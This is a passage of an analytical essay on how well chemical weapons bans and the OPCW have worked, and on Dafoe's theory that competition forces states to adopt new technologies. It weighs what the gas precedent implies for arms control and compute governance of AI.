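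The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported, although the 19 problems were still open. Syria was originally required to resolve all of them first, but in November 2025 the members had let the Council consider partial progress. This rewarded a cooperating government, but Syria's good standing no longer means that its declaration is complete. Flatoff quotes Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, as doubting that a declaration can ever be "100-percent accurate".

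Libya followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Muammar Gaddafi's government declared its mustard agent in 2004, and the authorities that replaced it declared more in 2011 and 2012. In both countries, the hidden weapons came to light after the government that hid them had fallen. Two cases are not many, but only eight states declared having chemical weapons. The two cases suggest that inspectors can detect a false declaration without being able to correct it, and that a determined government can keep some weapons for as long as it stays in power.

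### The difference between knowledge and readiness

To use gas on a large scale, an army needs much more than a few dozen bombs. It needs factories, a steady supply of ingredients, filled munitions, safe storage, trained crews and protective gear for its own soldiers. An army can lack all of these even if its country has excellent chemists.

Nobody has tested how quickly a modern army could rebuild a chemical warfare force, so any estimate has to come from history. Iraq's years of trial and error and Iran's few attacks suggest that building one is slow, even for a country at war.

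The First World War suggests that a rich industrial country could make chemical weapons faster. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months after the Germans first used it at Ypres, largely because factories already made chlorine for other purposes. But the attack went badly, and chlorine would achieve little against soldiers with modern masks. A country with a large chemical industry could probably produce something crude within months, but would need years to build an arsenal that was effective against a well-equipped enemy. The enemy might notice the preparations and would have time to buy more masks and suits.

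The CWC has probably made this delay longer. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could have started a chemical war with the shells they already had. Today the United States and Russia would first have to replace the factories and munitions they destroyed. The knowledge has survived, as Viviani's 1920 argument implied, but most countries can no longer act on it at short notice.

CSIS worries that such readiness no longer matters much. The attackers in Salisbury needed only a perfume bottle of poison, and Assad's forces needed only chlorine and helicopters they already had. A small programme can fit inside a laboratory with a legitimate purpose, so there may be no large factory for satellites or inspectors to notice. CSIS also argues that an attacker's gains from small attacks add up, while governments respond only to the latest attack.

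The attacks in Syria support this argument well, since most used chlorine and drew no military response. The evidence is less clear for CSIS's prediction that chemical weapons use would almost certainly grow unless governments adapted. The tear gas in Ukraine and the allegations in Sudan fit the prediction, but investigators have confirmed few lethal attacks since those in Syria became rare.

Small attacks also put far fewer people at risk than large arsenals do. A poisoner with a few grams of nerve agent can kill a defector and perhaps some bystanders, and a besieging army with chlorine can terrify a town, but neither can harm as many people as the armies of 1918 did with gas. The CWC's inspections work best against the large arsenals that could cause the most deaths. The OPCW can do more about small attacks after they happen than before, by identifying the poison and sometimes the attacker,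 but it depends on its members to impose any punishment.

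## The argument that competition forces adoption, and its use in debates about AI

People who call a technology inevitable often don't explain why everyone would have to adopt it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe's explanation is that a state can turn down a useful technology only until it faces a rival that has adopted it. He calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. It grew out of his doctoral work in the early 2010s, years before he became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which builds some of the most advanced AI.

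The theory is a limited defence of technological determinism, a family of claims that technology develops according to its own logic and shapes societies more than they shape it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. Many prefer social constructivism, which explains machines by the interests, beliefs and disputes of the people who made them. Military historians have largely avoided this debate, but Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that they can slip into determinism without noticing.

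### How the theory works

States adopt different technologies because their rulers, cultures and institutions differ. When a technology makes one state richer or better at fighting, its rivals must adopt it too or risk losing land, trade or independence. Over time, the surviving states come to resemble one another in whatever wins wars and creates wealth, though they may still differ in everything else.

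Historians of technology have a saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A government can anticipate defeat and adopt the technology before losing a war, much as an engineer tests a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. An adoption that looks like a free choice may therefore reflect fear of a rival.

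Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, largely gave up guns for about 250 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and modern cannon to demand trade. The shogunate fell within fifteen years, and the new government set out to copy Western industry and weapons.

Dafoe says the Japanese lost the technology altogether. But Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past weapons bans, report that the government still ordered a few hundred small guns every other year. It gathered the gunsmiths in one city and paid them whether they worked or not. The Japanese could still make guns, but had stopped improving them. Perry's cannon fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannon were over 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

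In England, Henry VIII limited guns to the rich in 1523, but he allowed all males aged 16 or over to have them when he went to war with France twenty years later. Japan refused guns for longer because it was an island with weak neighbours and few enemies at home.

### Where the theory applies

Dafoe observes that scholars who study single inventions in detail usually find that human choices shaped them, while those who compare centuries find patterns that nobody chose. He thinks both can be right. He compares history to the sea, where the wind makes ripples and the Moon makes tides. Someone who understands the tides still cannot predict the next ripple, and Dafoe's theory is similarly a poor guide to what one cabinet will decide in one war.

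An invented example shows why the scale matters. Suppose that refusing a weapon gives a state a 1% chance each year of a ruinous defeat it would otherwise have avoided. Over ten years the risk is about 10%, so a single government could refuse and would probably avoid such a defeat. Over a century the risk is 63%, and about 32 of fifty such states would be defeated. If the yearly risk were only 0.1%, the risk over a century would be under 10%, and historians would struggle to distinguish those few defeats from all the others.

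The pressure also depends on how fierce the competition is and how much the technology helps. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though he thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments. Gas is a moderately effective weapon that has existed for little more than a century, so his theory does not imply that every state should have adopted it by now.

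### Did competition select against gas?

A defender of the theory can argue that competition worked normally and selected against gas. Armies tried it, found that explosives and aircraft were usually more effective, and spent their money on those instead. They all adopted the gas mask, which was cheap and protected against a real danger. On this reading, competition explains both the spread of masks and the decline of gas.

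Meselson's comparison of gas with explosives supports the view that gas was useless, at least for modern armies. The fact that armies gave it up cannot show this by itself.

A critic can answer that an army's judgement of what is useful depends on its doctrine, its rulers and what it believes about the enemy. The Dupuy Institute, which draws on the work of the American military historian Trevor Dupuy, stresses that armies have needed suitable leaders and national coordination to absorb new weapons successfully. Saddam Hussein's distrust of his officers, and his later decision to give them more freedom, both affected how useful gas could be to Iraq.

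False beliefs about a rival can matter too. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that Germany developed gas in the First World War partly because it feared that France would use it first. American newspapers had reported a French shell that released poison gas, but no such shell existed. If those reports influenced the Germans, competition pushed them towards gas because of a mistaken belief about France, before anyone knew how useful gas would be.

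| | If competition selected against gas | If doctrine, regime and belief decided | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that scrap their gas | They lose nothing by it | Some lose by it and accept the loss | No clear case of a state that suffered for it |
| Who uses gas | Armies with poor alternatives, against people without masks | Leaders in the same position disagree | Mostly weak or static armies, but Khomeini and his Revolutionary Guards disagreed |
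| Gas masks | Nearly every army buys them | Some armies neglect them out of habit | Nearly all modern armies issue them |
| A new agent that defeats masks | Nearly every threatened state adopts it in time | Some refuse at a real military cost | Nobody has invented one |

Iran after 1988 is an awkward case for the argument that competition forces adoption. If competition leads states to copy the weapons used against them, Iran should have built a large chemical arsenal after Iraq's gas attacks. Iran says it destroyed its mustard agent and then joined the CWC, though the United States accuses it of developing new chemical weapons. A defender of the argument could reply that Iraq's defeat in 1991 removed most of the danger, or that the treaty protected Iran more cheaply than an arsenal would have.

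Many of the differences in doctrine and regime that the critic cites concern who used gas and when. They do not refute Dafoe's theory, because it predicts little about single decisions. A state can also survive a bad choice. If Legro is right, Britain made poor use of its submarines early in the Second World War, and it still won.

Defenders and critics of the argument disagree about weapons that give their owners a large and lasting advantage. Defenders expect states that refuse such a weapon to give in or lose, while critics expect some to hold out and survive. The history of gas cannot settle this because gas usually had only a small advantage over other weapons. That history fits Dafoe's theory, but the history of any weapon with so small an advantage probably would.

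### What writers on AI take from the ban on gas

Writers on AI cite many precedents besides gas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars have drawn analogies from bodies as different as the international aviation agency and the physics laboratory CERN, and from arms treaties including the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) prefer the nuclear analogy because the stakes were existential and hostile superpowers learned to check on each other, but they accept that chemical treaties could offer lessons too.

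Scharre and Lamberth use the example of gas most carefully. They think arms control works when states want it and can carry it out. How much states want it depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. Carrying it out depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether others can check that they do, and how many countries have to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth best illustrate their argument by contrasting gas with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet states keep them because nothing else does the same job. But Scharre and Lamberth also point out that gas at least forces an enemy to fight in masks, and that more states would use it if military value were all that mattered. They therefore do not conclude that states ban only useless weapons.

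They also ask why armies used gas in the First World War but hardly at all in the battles of the Second, although treaties banned it in both wars. In their view, the main difference was that by 1939 governments knew gas would not change the outcome much and would bring retaliation. This is a good explanation, but it leaves out Legro's account of military cultures and Price's account of how the ban kept armies from preparing. They are less reliable on the Iran-Iraq war. They describe extensive chemical use by both sides, but Iran probably made only a handful of chemical attacks.

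*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version that Lamberth and Scharre published in 2023, adds evidence that restraint has to be mutual. It cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always responded with violations of its own, and he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

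Under Scharre and Lamberth's framework, a rule of "no AI" would be much less clear than "no gas", because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. They compare such a rule to nineteenth-century states promising not to industrialise. But governments of that period did restrict particular products of industry, such as gas shells and exploding bullets, without trying to ban chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth think states might similarly ban particular military uses of AI.

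Such bans would be hard to check. A government could change a weapon's software soon after inspectors left, whereas restoring a chemical arsenal requires rebuilding factories and refilling munitions. Scharre and Lamberth suggest focusing on things outsiders can see. States could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run, or agree how unmanned ships should behave near other vessels. They could also restrict the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

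### The case that AI is harder to restrain

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law, draws a more pessimistic lesson in an essay for the Hoover Institution. She attributes the success of the chemical weapons ban to a strong taboo and an organisation that can carry out inspections. She lists four obstacles to doing the same for AI: states cannot agree what an autonomous weapon is, civilian programs can serve military purposes, great powers fear falling behind, and algorithms leave few physical traces. She adds that attempts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

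Trabucco makes the chemical ban sound easier than it was. She describes chemical agents as things that lawyers could clearly identify and ban, which was not true of chlorine, and she leaves out Syria's hidden stockpile. The obstacles she identifies are real for AI, but two of them, definition and dual use, also existed for chemical weapons and differ only in degree. The fear of falling behind is a bigger difference, because few armies thought they would lose a war by giving up gas.

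Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on failures of cooperation, makes this point in more detail. He compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds it harder to restrain on most of them. Gas had limited value, nearly all of it military, whereas AI could bring both military power and economic growth. Companies would therefore still develop AI if armies stopped competing, and armies would still want it if companies slowed down.

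Dasdan's other comparisons follow from this. Armies that gave up gas had conventional weapons for almost every task, but he sees no close substitute for AI. Governments risk disgrace by making nerve agents but gain prestige by leading in AI. Inspectors can visit chemical plants, but developers can copy a finished AI model instantly and hide much of their work. Building the most advanced models is very expensive, which limits the number of developers, but copying and using existing ones is cheaper.

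He also thinks there may be less time to agree on rules for AI. Governments had decades to learn from gas attacks before they agreed on the CWC, whereas rules for the most dangerous AI might have to exist before anyone uses it. But the Hague Declaration had banned gas shells almost sixteen years before Ypres. That early ban supports his case because it didn't stop the war's gas attacks, but it also weakens his case because later bans were built on it.

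These ratings are Dasdan's own judgement. In his theory, a race is the only stable outcome if each competitor gains by racing whatever the others do. If all of them would also be better off holding back together, the race is a trap. He admits he has not established either condition for AI in general. If competitors would hold back once they trusted the others to do the same, good inspections could be enough to prevent a race.

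Gas in the Second World War was probably this easier kind of problem. Striking first offered little advantage, and both sides expected to suffer from retaliation, so neither had a strong reason to start even without an enforceable agreement. Whether AI is similar depends on how much advantage an early lead gives. A country that expected a rival's lead to be decisive could not count on being able to retaliate later.

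Dasdan's example of competitive pressure is the drone war in Ukraine. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. By one account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. These failures give both armies a reason to let drones guide themselves for the last part of their flight.

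The same two armies have not used nerve agents on each other. The contrast between drones and nerve agents fits Dafoe's theory well, since drones have been far more useful to both armies than lethal gas would have been. But no treaty bans drones, and few people feel about them as they do about gas, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of military value. Dasdan also notes that the armies had no agreement limiting drones, so the war can't show whether one would have held.

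### The chemical treaty as a model for controlling computers

Other writers see the CWC as something to copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes international control of the computing power used to build advanced AI, modeled on the CWC and its inspectors. It argues that chemical ingredients and factories also have peaceful uses, so a treaty has to monitor supplies without closing the industry.

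In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain that whether arms control is likely to work depends on how easily outsiders can tell a military technology from its civilian version, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look much more closely to find a violation. If the technology is also used throughout the economy, close inspections expose many secrets unrelated to weapons.

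An article in War on the Rocks applies this idea to AI and places large computing clusters between the easy and the hard cases. Inspectors could find and count clusters of thousands of advanced chips, because these are physical objects, but they would not learn from doing so what the owners were using them for.

Fujimoto and Benz describe the same gap by comparing AI with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce a limit on the number of chips long before they could enforce a rule about what a model can do.

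The CWC is also a weaker model than some of its admirers think, because in practice its inspectors rarely check sites that governments have not declared. A treaty on computing power that worked the same way would probably cover large, declared data centres and miss some hidden ones.

### What the analogy can support

The history of gas includes many clear exceptions to the claim that every state able to make a useful weapon will adopt and use it, so adoption is not automatic. This does not refute Dafoe's theory, because he argues only that competition wears down refusals over time when the advantage is large.

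Concluding that states can forgo AI is a much bigger step. It requires further premises, which held at least partly for gas but may not hold for AI.

| Premise | Chemical weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it up costs little | Explosives did most of the same work | It has large civilian as well as military benefits |
| States can say what they are banning | Fairly clear, with difficult cases such as chlorine | Unclear for AI as a whole, clearer for particular weapons |
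| Others can detect cheating in time | Likely for large arsenals, unlikely for small stocks | Possible for large computing clusters, very hard for software |
| Cheating brings a heavy penalty | Retaliation, lost allies and disgust | Leaders gain prestige, and retaliation may come too late |
| The world can survive some cheating | Secret stocks killed many people but did not decide the fate of other countries | Depends on how much harm one developer could do |

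The last premise gets little attention in these comparisons, although it could matter more than any other. People call the CWC a success even though Assad broke it for years, because his chlorine attacks threatened few people outside Syria. If a single advanced AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, as Dasdan assumes, a treaty with a few violators might fail completely. If the danger is smaller, imperfect compliance could be good enough, as it has been with chemical weapons.

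The premises are easiest to defend for narrow bans. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN weapons treaty in 2014, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that an expert group has met every year since 2017. A ban on one kind of autonomous weapon would leave armies with other weapons and would not restrict civilian AI. Such a ban would be much more like a ban on gas than an agreement to stop developing general AI would be.

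Gas is also weaker evidence of moral restraint than it first appears. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a large gain because of harm to others. Many governments hardly meet that standard, because they held back from using gas when they expected little gain or feared for their own people. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technological restraint, argues more broadly that states have delayed or abandoned many promising technologies that people at the time thought inevitable. Such cases show that restraint is possible, but estimating how common it is would also require counting the cases in which restraint failed.

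The early stage of AI development may help or hinder restraint. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. Lamberth and Scharre add that armies give up a weapon more readily before they depend on it, but warn that states may keep their options open while they are unsure what a new technology is worth. Governments gave up their gas only after decades of experience with it, and they have no such experience with the most advanced AI.

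Critics of the AI industry object that calling AI inevitable discourages people from trying to change its course. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that reformers need a realistic idea of what is possible, so that they do not waste effort on changes that competition will undo. Both points have merit. A government that believes its rivals cannot be restrained will probably not offer them an agreement, and its speed will then give them a reason to hurry.
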